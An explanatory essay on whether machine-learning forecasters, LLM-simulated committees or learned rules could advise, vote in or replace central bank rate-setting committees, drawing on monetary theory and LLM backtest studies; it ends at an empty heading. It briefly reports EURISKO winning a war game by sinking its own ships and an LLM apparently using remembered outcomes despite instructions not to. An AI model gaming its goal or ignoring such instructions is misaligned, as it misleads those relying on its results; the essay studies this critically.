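# Machine forecasters in interest-rate decisions: what would have to be shown before they advise, vote or replace a central bank committee

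## How interest rates are set and what a machine could take over

Central banks steer inflation and employment mainly by setting one short-term interest rate, the policy rate. In most rich countries a committee sets it by majority vote, working from forecasts that the bank's economists make using statistical models and their own judgement. Machine-learning models, which find patterns in data without a person specifying them first, now help with some of those forecasts. Researchers have also built simulated committees out of large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, and these simulations reproduce many past rate decisions. How much of the committee's job a machine could take over, and what would have to be shown first, depends on what the job consists of.

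### The rate, the target and the delay

In the United States the policy rate is the federal funds rate. The Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC* defines it as the rate at which banks and similar institutions lend one another their balances at the Federal Reserve overnight. Hardly anyone outside banking borrows at that rate, but changes in it affect other short-term rates, long-term rates, exchange rates and the amount of credit, and eventually employment, output and prices. When the rate rises, mortgages and business loans become more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. Central banks usually change rates in steps of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points).

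Central bank committees aim for a rate of inflation, very often 2%. Congress has given the Federal Reserve (the Fed) two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed defines stable prices as a 2% annual rise in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), according to IANS's *US Fed sets up AI task force to guide policy*. In Britain the government sets the target, also 2%, and the Bank of England has to meet it.

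Changes in interest rates affect prices slowly. Borrowers on fixed-rate loans go on paying the old rate until the loan runs out, firms finish the factories they have started, and many wages change only once a year. Economists commonly estimate that a rate change takes a year or more, often closer to two, to have its full effect on inflation, though they disagree about the exact length. Because a committee can no longer change this month's inflation, it bases its decision on a forecast, which a machine could produce.

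### From the data to the vote

The Fed's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), has twelve voting members: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other eleven regional Reserve Bank presidents, who serve one-year turns. The presidents without a vote still attend and argue. The law requires only four meetings a year, but since 1981 the committee has held eight, five to eight weeks apart, according to an archived Federal Reserve page. Each regular meeting takes two days, and the St. Louis Fed's *Introduction to the FOMC (Federal Open Market Committee)* notes that members can meet more often, by teleconference if necessary.

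Before a meeting, the Fed's economists collect the latest figures and write a staff forecast, along with alternative scenarios. At the meeting, as *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) describes it, the staff present the forecast, members give prepared statements on the data and the rate they favour, the chair opens a discussion, and the committee votes. Dissent is fairly rare and mostly serves to put another view on record. The staff's forecast documents stay confidential for about five years, so outsiders must wait that long to compare a machine's forecast with the staff's.

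The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee is smaller, with nine voting members: the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outside members whom the finance minister appoints. It too has eight scheduled meetings a year, and it publishes the vote and the minutes with the decision.

The FOMC agreed at one meeting and split at the next in the second half of 2026. In July it voted nine to three to hold its rate at 3.5–3.75%, with the three dissenters wanting a rise. In September it voted twelve to none to raise the range to 3.75–4%. In October it voted ten to two to hold again (MundoNow, *Fed Holds Interest Rates Steady at 3.75%-4%; Two Officials Back Hike*, 2026). The October vote came days before national elections, and Gioino (2026) reported that traders were already betting on a rise in December (*Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*).

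### Four tasks inside one decision

A vote of that kind rests on four pieces of work, and they call for different abilities:

1. reading the present state of the economy;
2. forecasting what would happen under each possible path of the rate;
3. weighing those outcomes against one another;
4. deciding, and explaining the decision in public.

A rate-setting committee has to estimate the current state of the economy, because some data arrive after it votes and statistical agencies revise many figures, sometimes by a lot. When the FOMC voted on 28 October 2026, it knew that consumer prices had risen 3.7% over the year to September and that unemployment stood at 4.2%. It did not yet have September's PCE inflation, the measure its own target uses, or the growth figure for the third quarter. Both were due the next morning, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*.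 A machine that quickly combines many partial signals might improve the committee's estimate.

A machine can have an excellent record of predicting inflation and still be a poor guide to what a rate change would do, which is harder to predict. The Tribune's *US Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh calls for task force* reports forecasts of the easier kind. In September 2026 the median FOMC projection put PCE inflation at 3.7% for 2026 and 2.3% for 2027, with the policy rate at 4.1% at the end of both years. Each participant makes these projections on the assumption that the rate follows the path he or she thinks right. To choose a rate, a committee has to compare what would happen to inflation and jobs if the rate stayed where it is with what would happen if it rose by half a point. Past data are a poor basis for that comparison. Committees raised rates because inflation was high, so high rates and high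 inflation appear together in the record, and a model that learns only correlations may wrongly predict the effect of a rise.

Weighing needs something that no forecast contains. Economists often write it as a loss function, a formula for how bad each combination of inflation and unemployment is, for example

loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ × (unemployment − u*)²

where u* is the unemployment rate that counts as full employment and λ (lambda) is the weight on missing it. Take invented figures, with u* at 4.2%. Suppose that holding the rate leads to 3% inflation and 4.2% unemployment, and that raising it leads to 2.8% and 4.8%. Holding then has a loss of 1. Raising has a loss of 0.64 + 0.36λ. The two tie when λ is exactly 1. A member who puts less weight than that on unemployment should vote to raise, and a member who puts more on it should vote to hold, even if they accept the same forecast to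 the last decimal. Congress named both goals and supplied no λ. The 10–2 split in October could have come from different forecasts or from different weights, and the tally alone cannot settle which.

Explaining is part of the policy too, since lenders set longer-term rates based on what they expect the committee to do next. After the September rise, futures prices implied a more than 70% chance of another in October. Then New York Fed president John Williams and vice chair Philip Jefferson said that the September move had given the committee time to assess the economy. Their remarks lowered the odds to below 30%, and by the morning of the decision the odds were under 10%, according to Mint.

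A forecaster, human or machine, assesses the economy and predicts its course, but does not weigh competing goals or choose the rate. A machine that recommends a rate also needs weights for those goals. Its builders may have written them into a formula, or the machine may have copied them from the behaviour of past committees.

### Four kinds of machine

Statistical machine-learning models can forecast inflation from dozens of indicators, such as wages, energy prices and business surveys. They are fitted to past data, using a flexible relation between the indicators and later inflation. The forecast is either a single number or probabilities for a range of outcomes, and it doesn't include a recommended interest rate.

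An LLM can also forecast directly. A user gives it the latest figures and news in a written prompt, and it replies with a number and usually with reasons. Its answer also draws on its training text. When it is asked to forecast from a past date, that text may include accounts of what happened next.

In a simulated committee, several LLM agents each receive a policymaker's profile and the same economic data, then discuss and vote. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's version, twelve agents each speak once about the economy and once about the interest rate before a simulated chair proposes a rate.

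A program can learn a rate rule by trial and error, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning. It sets the rate repeatedly in a model economy and keeps the adjustments that lower its loss. The resulting rule gives a rate for any state of that economy.

These machines cover different parts of the decision. Statistical models and LLM forecasters only produce forecasts unless a user asks for more. A learned rule also weighs competing goals, but its builders chose the weights and built the model economy in which it learned. The simulated committee is the easiest to misread because it produces a debate, a vote and a rate, and so seems to make the whole decision. It is usually tested on whether it picks the rate that the real committee chose, so a high score shows skill at predicting the committee, which may itself have been wrong.

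### Four roles, from tool to replacement

How much a machine's error matters depends on who has to act on its output. The same inflation model could support back-office staff or, combined with a loss function, set the rate by itself.

As a staff tool, the machine supplies material to the economists who write the staff forecast. They can correct its output, average it with that of other models or discard it, and committee members may never see it on its own. Since late 2022, for example, economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) have used a machine-learning model of inflation with about 60 indicators in preparing rate decisions, according to *Kako je umjetna inteligencija natjerala središnje banke da preispitaju inflaciju*, a Croatian article on AI and central banks from Forbes Hrvatska.

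An independent challenger reports directly to the committee, not through the staff. Members have to hear its forecast or recommended rate, and perhaps answer it, but they remain free to vote against it. Sinclair and Kazinnik did something close to this outside the Fed in July 2025, when they ran their simulated committee hours before the real FOMC met. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* reports the exercise, which Sinclair likens to a flight simulator. A central bank would have a challenger if it required its members to read such a result before voting and to say where they differed from it.

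A machine that joined a committee as a voting member would have one vote, equal to any other member's. The only examples are hypothetical. One machine vote would not have changed the outcome of the FOMC's 10–2 decision of October 2026. On the Bank of England's committee, it would decide the rate if the other eight members were split four against four. Every FOMC seat belongs to a governor or a Reserve Bank president, so Congress would have to change the law before a machine could join.

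A machine that replaces the committee sets the rate itself. People might still choose the target and keep the power to switch the machine off, but nobody would vote on each decision. *SimFOMC*, a newsletter piece from the cryptocurrency trade publication Blockworks, argues under the heading "The case for an all-AI FOMC" that a model able to predict reliably what a person will say and do could do that person's job. This argument leaves out the weighing that goes into a decision. A perfect copy of today's committee would repeat its mistakes, and it would have nobody to copy once the committee had gone. Kazinnik and Sinclair, who built the simulation, do not claim that it could replace the committee. Their slides for a talk at the ECB, *Synthetic FOMC* (2026), offer AI agents as tools for modelling the policy process, "not as replacements for policymakers".

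Economists have argued for decades over how far rate decisions should be left to a rule or an outside agent. That argument is most relevant to whether a machine should vote on rates or replace the committee.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

No public report up to November 2026 describes a central bank giving a machine a vote or a formal seat on its rate-setting committee. This doesn't prove that none has, especially among smaller central banks that publish little about their procedures. News.ru's *В Центробанке рассказали, как используют искусственный интеллект*, which relays the state agency TASS, reports that Elvira Nabiullina, head of the Bank of Russia, told a press conference that the bank uses AI for routine operations and initial data analysis but not for discussing or deciding monetary policy.

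Central banks commonly use AI below that line. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves the world's central banks, counted them among the users of AI tools in *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024). By October 2026, Mustacchi was describing AI as part of central banking's analytical machinery and asking who answers for the judgements that follow from it, in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (2026).

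The strongest statement about AI from the head of a large central bank came from Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman. He said in October 2026 that it would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts, according to a reporter's online post relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change* (2026). He complained that the Fed tortures its data with old-fashioned models to find the underlying trend of inflation, and said relief was not far off. His claim was about reading data and forecasting, and he gave no date for it.

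Warsh has also set up five task forces, each led by three outsiders, to review every part of how the Fed does its job, as Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy* reported in November. The AI work he has described in public is about AI's effects on the economy. Fed staff have begun to model cases where AI displaces workers or disappointing share prices drag the wider market down, and a task force was to report by the end of the year on what AI means for future policy. Neither IANS nor Mint mentions any plan to give a machine a part in the vote.

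## What theory says for and against handing over the decision

Economists proposed letting a machine set interest rates on its own decades before machine learning could forecast inflation. Most of the case for delegation still comes from their arguments.

### Friedman's computer

The economist Milton Friedman wanted the Fed to give up its discretion and let the quantity of money grow by the same percentage every year. In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) told members of Congress that steady growth of 3% a year would have spared the country two decades of inflation. He said it would also have turned the Fed into a modest accounting agency, and more people would have noticed that "you might as well replace it with a computer". He may well have suggested this earlier, since he told the Cato Institute in the late 1990s that he had favoured the idea for many years.

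Friedman argued in 1984 that officials, like businessmen, follow their own interests. Nobody would rank the chairman of a Fed that mechanically followed a rule as the second most important person in the country. He concluded that the Fed's officials would always persuade themselves that such a rule was bad for the country, and that appointing better people would make little difference.

Friedman's *The Case for Overhauling the Federal Reserve*, a mid-1980s essay that a blog reposted in 2012, describes one version of the program, which would have been short. The Fed would estimate how many government bonds it must buy over six months to meet its money target, divide by 26, publish the schedule and buy that amount every week. He and his wife Rose had also drafted a constitutional amendment to keep the growth of government-issued money between 3% and 5% a year.

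In one of his last interviews, reprinted in Mankiw's *Mac or PC?* (2007), Friedman still liked the idea of handing the decision to a computer, though he said it depended "very much on how the computer is programmed". He conceded that a wise manager would occasionally do better than a fixed rate of money growth, but he thought those occasions rare and expected the computer to prevent any major inflation or depression.

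The rule doesn't adjust when people's demand for money shifts. If they want to hold more cash and the rule supplies no more, spending falls, as the economics blog Uneasy Money discusses. A shift of this kind affected Friedman's own forecast in the 1984 talk. He used money growth, adjusted for new types of bank account, to predict inflation of 6–8% by the end of that year, but inflation stayed near 4%.

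### Promises that a free committee cannot keep

Until 1977, defenders of discretion could easily answer Friedman by arguing that discretion was at least as good as any rule, because a committee that is free to choose can copy a good rule and depart from it when circumstances demand. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* credits the idea of dynamic inconsistency with weakening this argument.

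The idea came from Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They imagined policymakers who know exactly how policy works and agree on their goals, but still get bad results by choosing the best action each time. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government doesn't want anyone to build there and says it won't build dams. But people know that once enough houses are there, the government will build dams to protect them, so they build.

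The same thing happens with inflation, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose unemployment is 4.2% when inflation turns out as people expected, and falls by one point for every point of surprise inflation. The committee wants 2% inflation and 3.2% unemployment, and tries to keep the sum of the squares of the two misses as small as possible. If everybody expects 2% inflation, its best choice is 2.5%, which lowers unemployment to 3.7%. Employers and unions can work that out, so they expect more than 2%, and the committee then goes higher still. The process stops when expected and actual inflation both reach 3%, because any further surprise would increase the sum. Unemployment is then back at 4.2%. A committee that had no choice but to deliver 2% inflation would have had the same unemployment with one point less inflation.

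Replacing the committee with a machine doesn't automatically fix this. A program that recalculates the best rate at every meeting, using the same goals, also ends up at 3%. Kydland and Prescott's paper criticised this kind of step-by-step optimisation, which engineers call optimal control. A machine has an advantage only if it follows a fixed rule and people believe that nobody will change it. In this example, the committee could also remove the temptation less drastically by aiming for 4.2% unemployment. A human committee can adopt that target as easily as a programmer can give it to a machine.

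Unlike most arguments for using machines, this one supports only replacing the committee. If a machine just advises, members keep all their power and can ignore the advice when a little extra inflation looks attractive.

### A formula for the rate

Friedman's rule took no notice of the state of the economy. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed one that does:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

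Here r is the federal funds rate, p is inflation over the previous four quarters, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. With inflation at 2% and output on trend, the formula gives 4%. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. The formula closely tracked the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, except after the stock-market crash of October 1987.

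With inflation of 3.7% and output assumed to be on trend, the formula gives 3.7 + 0 + 0.85 + 2 = 6.55% for the autumn of 2026, when the FOMC's range was 3.75–4%. (Taylor measured inflation with a broader price index, which would change the result somewhat.) The final 2 is his estimate of the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. A person has to choose that number before a computer can apply the formula, and choosing 1 instead lowers the result to 5.55%.

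Taylor himself wrote that operating a rule takes judgement and "cannot be done by computer". His main example was the oil shock of 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and the average monthly oil price rose from $17 in July to $36 in October. Following the formula exactly would have meant raising rates. But the price of oil for delivery in December 1991 rose by only about $4 a barrel, while the current price rose by $25, which suggested that the shock was temporary and that a rate rise would be a mistake.

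This part of his objection is weaker now, because a present-day model can use oil futures, surveys and several price indexes at once, and learn when a price rise tends to fade. His other example, the emergency supply of funds to banks after the 1987 crash, is harder to answer, because few such episodes exist to learn from. Taylor suggested that Fed staff print the formula's rate in the committee's briefing books as one input among several, which makes it a staff tool. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy by the Federal Reserve*, "a surprising number of economists" would have gone further and let a simple rule replace Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, and his committee.

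Fewer people advocate handing the decision to AI outright. Macro Hive, an investment-research firm, made the case in a 2025 series of deliberately far-fetched predictions, so it may have been only half serious. It argued that the Fed failed to foresee the inflation that followed its new policy framework of 2020, and that central banks have since reacted mostly to the latest figures. It said AI could analyse the economy, estimate the effect of a rate change, suggest a move and write the announcement, and that politicians could no longer accuse the central bank of bias.

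Human failures, however, don't show that a machine would have done better. The accusations might also continue, since politicians could accuse whoever chose the machine's goals. Friedman would not have shared the hope for a perfectly independent central bank. He thought it intolerable that unelected people had the power to cause a depression, and he wanted a computer partly because it would take that power away.

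### Why a good forecast can look wrong

The case for an AI central banker leans heavily on forecasting skill, which is surprisingly hard to see in the record of a central bank that does its job. Suppose that

inflation = u − 0.5r

where u is the inflation that would follow if the rate stayed put, and r is the number of points by which the committee raises it. The target is 2%. If u is 4, a rise of 4 points brings inflation down to 2%. (Real economies respond more slowly and less predictably.) Machine A correctly forecasts u each time, and the committee acts on it. Machine B always forecasts 2%.

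| u | Rate rise | Actual inflation | A's forecast | A's miss | B's forecast | B's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A misses by 1.5 points on average, and B never misses. But B contains no information, and its perfect record depends on the committee following A. If the committee switched from A to B when u was 4, it would leave the rate unchanged, inflation would be 4%, and B would miss by 2 points.

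Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, made the same point about indicators such as commodity prices. If the central bank already responds to an indicator in the right way, the indicator will show no power to predict inflation, but the bank would be wrong to ignore it for that reason. Low forecasting power can mean that an indicator is useless or that the bank is using it well, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

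A forecast can be adjusted for a rate change if it states the rate path it assumes and the user knows how much the rate affects inflation. A's forecast of 4% assumed an unchanged rate. A user who knows that each point on the rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points can subtract 0.5 × 4 and get 2%, which is what happened. But if inflation had been 3% after the 4-point rise, u might have been 5, or u might have been 4 with each point lowering inflation by only 0.25. We cannot tell from one outcome whether the forecast of u or the assumed effect of the rate was wrong.

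Choosing the interest-rate path for a forecast is also difficult. Woodford (2013), in *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks*, describes how the Bank of England used to forecast inflation on the assumption that its rate would stay constant. In February 2004, assuming a constant 4% rate, it forecast that inflation would pass 2% after two years and still be rising. This gave the Bank reason to expect to raise the rate before long, which contradicted the assumption. That August it switched to the path that financial markets expected, but it might not expect to follow that path either. Woodford concludes that a consistent forecast has to include the central bank's own likely behaviour. A machine that produces such a forecast must therefore predict the committee's decisions as well as the economy.

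### When people react to the policy

In the table, the 0.5 stayed the same whatever the committee did. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such numbers change when policy changes, because people adapt to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose that unions have learned to demand large pay rises whenever oil becomes dearer, because the central bank usually lets inflation follow. In a model fitted to those years, expensive oil will lead to high inflation. If a stricter central bank takes over and the unions believe it will keep inflation down, they will ask for less, and the model's inflation forecasts will be too high. More data from the old years would narrow the model's stated margin of error without correcting those forecasts.

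Some indicators are more likely than others to stop predicting inflation once the central bank acts on them. Woodford's 1994 paper separates indicators that pick up the causes of inflation directly from those that reflect what people expect. Market interest rates predict inflation largely because investors expect it, so the link can break when the central bank starts to act on those rates. In his deliberately absurd example, yields on short-term government debt have predicted inflation, so the Fed decides to raise its rate whenever they are high. But raising the rate pushes those yields up, which calls for another rise. A machine-learning model that picks its inputs purely for past accuracy would not screen out indicators of this kind.

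The earlier formula can also show what happens when the committee follows a good forecaster. In this example, the machine has data on u, while the committee sees only the machine's forecast and raises the rate by 2 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 2%. The machine's builders want it to correctly predict inflation after the committee has reacted.

With u at 4, a forecast of 4% would be wrong, because the committee would raise the rate by 4 points and inflation would be 2%. The only forecast that comes true is 3%, which leads the committee to raise the rate by 2 points and leaves inflation at 3%, above target. The committee may notice that a forecast of 3% meant a pressure of 4, and so raise the rate by 4 points for each point the forecast is above target. The accurate forecast is then about 2.7%, and inflation is still above target. Whatever response the committee chooses,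 it finds afterwards that it should have raised the rate by 2 points more for each point of excess.

A very large response would bring inflation close to target. If the interest rate moved 98 percentage points for each point of excess inflation, inflation would be 2.04%. But a forecasting error of a tenth of a point would then move the rate by almost 10 points. Woodford, who worked out the general version, objected that this gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

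Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied the problem in a fuller model, with slowly adjusting prices and shocks to both supply and demand. They found that if a central bank tries to keep private forecasts exactly on target, typically no set of expectations is consistent with the policy. With looser rules based on forecasts, the risk is that several sets of expectations could each prove correct. People might then expect inflation for no good reason, and the central bank's reaction to their forecasts could bring it about.

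In the simple example, the machine can avoid the problem by reporting u instead of the inflation it expects after the committee has acted. A central bank can set up its own model to do that, but it can't get u from bond prices, which already include guesses about the next rate decision. LLMs learn from news and commentary full of the same guesses, so instructing one to assume an unchanged rate may not remove them.

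The broader reply to the Lucas critique is to use a structural model, which describes how households and firms make decisions and form expectations, so economists can work out how behaviour would change under a new policy. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that central banks must ultimately rely on one. In a passage that Woolsey (2011) quotes, they have little objection to a bank using its own structural model and current data to find the rate that puts its forecast on target. A machine could do the same, so their result is an argument against following forecasts blindly, not against machines as such.

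But structural models give different results. Taylor cites a comparison of nine models covering several countries. In all of them the rate should respond to prices and output, but how strongly it should respond varies. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland therefore prefer a simple rule that does tolerably well in many models to one that is ideal in a single model. Structural models also usually assume that people understand the current policy. Taylor thought this unrealistic just after a change of policy, when people may not understand the new rule or believe it will last. Handing rate decisions to a machine would be such a change, so the models' predictions of its effects would be least reliable in the first years.

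### Goals that somebody has to write down

Even a machine with a perfect structural model needs a loss function with weights set in advance. Members of a human committee don't have to agree on weights, because they can vote for the same rate for different reasons. *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1997) shows that the weight on stable output determines how quickly the central bank should bring its inflation forecast back to target. Programmers can't avoid choosing this weight, because leaving it out is equivalent to setting it to zero.

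An incomplete loss function can have absurd results. Woodford's 2013 paper considers an economy in which a rate change has some effect on inflation after one year and a larger effect after two. Suppose inflation would stay at 4% with the rate at its starting level, and each point added to the rate lowers inflation by 0.25 points after one year and 0.5 points after two. Holding the rate about 2.7 points above its starting level would eventually keep inflation at 2%. A program whose only goal is to hit 2% every year from the start would instead raise the rate to 8 points above the starting level, then cut it to 8 below, then move it to 24 above and 40 below. Inflation would be exactly 2% each year, so the loss would be zero despite these swings.

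Any economist would spot this and add a penalty for large swings in the rate. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics doubts that people can do the same for situations nobody has foreseen. He places a central bank's work on a scale in his July 2023 column, *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*. Tasks like chess, with clear goals, fixed rules and endless practice, are at one end, and AI beats people at them. Routine rate recommendations based on something like the Taylor rule fall in the middle, and he thinks AI may come to make them better than human staff do. Financial crises and rapidly rising inflation are at the far end. They are rare and each is different, so there is little to learn from, and decision-makers may have to work out what they want during the crisis.

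Danielsson (2024), in *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor*, argues that it is "impossible to pre-specify all the objectives". His example is EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could move faster. An admiral would know not to do that, but nobody had thought to tell the program. Danielsson rates routine forecasting as a task with ample data and mostly clear goals, and dealing with global crises as one with almost no data and conflicting goals. He puts the frequency of crises at one in 43 years.

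Much of his argument concerns bank supervision and financial crises rather than interest rates, and in an earlier VoxEU column, *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, he and his colleagues expected AI to benefit monetary policy. But rate-setting also has emergencies, and he counts fast-rising inflation among them. A machine that performs well in quiet years might therefore fail in the few years when its decisions matter most.

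People do badly in those years too, and none of these problems by itself is a reason to prefer the committee. According to the same column, human central bankers also miss dangers nobody has imagined, and Danielsson concedes that people make mistakes more often than AI does. Friedman blamed the Fed's officials, who were free to change their goals at the time, for the depth of the Depression. The Lucas critique applies equally to a staff economist's forecast, and Kydland and Prescott were writing about human policymakers.

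People can notice halfway through a crisis that they are pursuing the wrong goal. A central bank could keep that ability by letting officials overrule the machine, although the VoxEU column warns that after years of good results they might have no working alternative when they needed one. An override also weakens Kydland and Prescott's argument. Officials who can switch the machine off in a crisis can also do so before an election, and unions and employers will set wages with that in mind.

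## Tests of machine forecasts on past and live data

The theoretical arguments mostly assume that a machine can forecast well. Researchers need a record of its forecasts to measure that skill, and the strength of that evidence depends on what information the machine already had when it made each forecast.

### From fitting the past to predicting the future

The easiest test is to fit a model to thirty years of inflation data and check how closely it reproduces the same data. A flexible model nearly always passes. For example, a formula with twelve adjustable numbers can match twelve months of inflation exactly and still be useless for predicting the thirteenth.

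A backtest is a harder, out-of-sample test, because the model is fitted without the data it has to forecast. The researcher fits the model to figures up to, say, December 2014, forecasts the next year, adds another month of data and repeats the process up to the present. But the researcher already has the later data, and can try fifty models and publish the one that happened to do best.

A forecast recorded before the outcome exists cannot draw on knowledge of that outcome. But live tests are slow, because a year-ahead forecast takes a year to score and a monthly statistic gives only twelve results a year. Someone who guesses at random whether inflation will rise or fall has about a one-in-five chance of being right in at least eight months out of twelve.

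A fair backtest also has to use the figures that were available at the time. On 30 January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It revised this to 6.2% four weeks later and to 8.9% in 2011. Economists call the figures as they stood on a given date a data vintage. If a backtest uses the 8.9% figure for a forecast dated early February 2009, the model's data contain a much stronger warning of recession than anybody had then. The vintage also affects the model's score. A forecast that output would shrink at an annual rate of 4% was off by 0.2 points measured against the first figure and by 4.9 points measured against the 2011 figure.

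Old data vintages and a moving cut-off date keep most hindsight out of a backtest of a statistical machine-learning model, because the model learns only from the data that the researcher gives it. But they can't prepare the model for conditions that those data don't contain. A random forest, one of the most popular methods, forecasts by averaging what happened in past months that resembled the present, so it can't forecast inflation higher than the highest in its data. Between 1992 and 2020, US consumer prices never rose by more than 5.6% over twelve months. A random forest fitted to inflation in those years could not have predicted the 9.1% of June 2022, whatever was happening to energy prices and wages. A linear model can forecast beyond the old range, but it relies on relationships estimated when inflation hardly moved. A backtest that ended in 2019 would not have revealed either weakness.

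### What an LLM remembers

Later data is harder to hide from an LLM. Its training text runs up to a date called the training cutoff, and a researcher who wants a forecast as of December 2014 can't easily remove what the model learned about 2015. Most researchers instruct the model in the prompt to ignore later information. If it uses that information anyway, the backtest suffers from look-ahead contamination, which means the forecast may be based partly on the actual outcome.

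*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 3.5 could recall quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. The model had no internet access and a training cutoff of April 2024. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation. A model with recall that accurate could do well on a test of past inflation forecasts with little forecasting ability. Its recall was much worse for GDP growth (about 1.1 points) and industrial production (2.6 points), and it missed many of the quarterly swings.

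The model also mixed up first-published and revised data. When Crane and colleagues asked it for GDP growth as first published, its answers behaved like an average with a weight of about 0.66 on the first figure and 0.34 on the fully revised one. For the last quarter of 2008, that mixture would give a fall of about 5.5%, but a forecaster in early February 2009 would have had only the first figure, a fall of 3.8%. Asking for the revised figure produced a similar mixture, with more weight on the revised number.

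A very good forecast may come from skill, so it is hard to prove from accuracy alone that a model ignored an instruction not to use later data. Crane and colleagues therefore looked at the errors in the model's recall. They gave it that instruction, asked for each quarter's GDP growth, and checked whether its answers were skewed in the direction of the following quarter's surprise, defined as the difference between actual growth and the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters.

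A simple comparison did not show the model's answers leaning towards the surprises. A comparison that allowed for current and recent growth and the professionals' expectations did, both in 1960–1989 and in 1990–2024 with 2020 left out. In the later period, each point of unexpected growth in the next quarter raised the model's estimate for the current quarter by about 0.16 points. The effect did not appear in an analysis of all the years together, and the test assumes that the professionals had used nearly all the information available to them. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary.

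Their forecasting results also suggest that telling the model to ignore later information did not work. They told it to forecast the next quarter from the middle of the current one, using only what people knew then. Over 1995–2019, it was about as accurate as the median professional forecaster, and often slightly better. But it was only modestly less accurate than when they let it use everything it knew, including the outcome. The gap should have been larger if the instruction had worked.

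The model also made mistakes about which figures had been published. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the researchers asked it which monthly figures were already out. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one of 13 indicators named a figure that the government had not yet released. In early January 2015, for example, it treated the December jobs report as published, although the report was not due until 9 January, a week later than usual. Telling the model to name a new release whenever it was at least 51% sure made its answers more accurate for construction spending, but less accurate for consumer prices, where it gave more premature answers.

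### The same model in a backtest and live

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared a backtest with live forecasts from the same LLM. They used GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when they set up the experiment in April 2024. For the live forecasts, they asked it every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025 to predict US consumer price inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. For the backtest, they asked the same question in October 2025, but told the model to pretend the date was one between January 2019 and April 2024 and to use no information from after that date.

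The researchers scored the model's nowcasts, its estimates for the current month, against the official figures and compared them with the daily nowcasts of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The table gives the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, and how often each forecaster got the direction of the change in inflation wrong. OpenAI had announced a training cutoff of April 2023 for the model, so the researchers split the backtest at that month.

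| Period | Test | GPT-4 Turbo: squared error | Cleveland Fed: squared error | Ratio | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong direction | Cleveland Fed: wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 – Apr 2023 | Backtest, before cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 – Apr 2024 | Backtest, after cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 – Jun 2025 | Live | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

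GPT-4 Turbo had its smallest squared error in the live test, mainly because inflation had steadied by then. The Cleveland Fed's error fell even further, so GPT-4 Turbo's error went from about twice the Cleveland Fed's before the cutoff to seven times as large in the live test. GPT-4 Turbo also got the direction wrong slightly more than half the time in the live test.

GPT-4 Turbo's performance had already collapsed before the live test, as soon as the backtest reached dates after the training cutoff. This is consistent with the model having reproduced past inflation figures from its training data. But it also had no news from after the cutoff, because it had no internet access and the prompt gave it no economic data, while the Cleveland Fed's nowcasts used new figures as they came out. The gap therefore reflects the lack of news as well as the lack of memorised data, and the experiment can't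 fully separate the two. Alam and colleagues also tried giving the model the top ten results of a Bing search. Its forecasts then varied more but were not necessarily more accurate, though the paper gives no figures for this trial.

The longer forecasts hardly changed from month to month, whatever inflation did. The model's first live answer was still close, forecasting 2.3% inflation for May 2025 when the official figure was 2.4%. But an almost constant forecast, like the 2% that the machine in the earlier example always predicted, will do well whenever inflation stays near its usual level. By June 2025, only the year-ahead forecasts from the first two months had reached their target dates. The paper's conclusion that the live forecasts were "largely inaccurate and stale" is therefore based on the nowcasts for inaccuracy and the longer forecasts for staleness.

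In the backtest, the researchers also found what looks like a leaked answer. They asked the model to forecast, as of May 2021, what inflation would be a year later. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, but 17.5% of the answers were exactly 8.6%. Actual inflation in May 2022 was 8.53%.

The model listed plausible sources with each forecast, such as official price data and IMF reports. But the researchers found no significant relation between the sources it cited and the numbers it gave, so a committee could not have used the list to check how the model reached a forecast.

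### Checking a backtest with a false date

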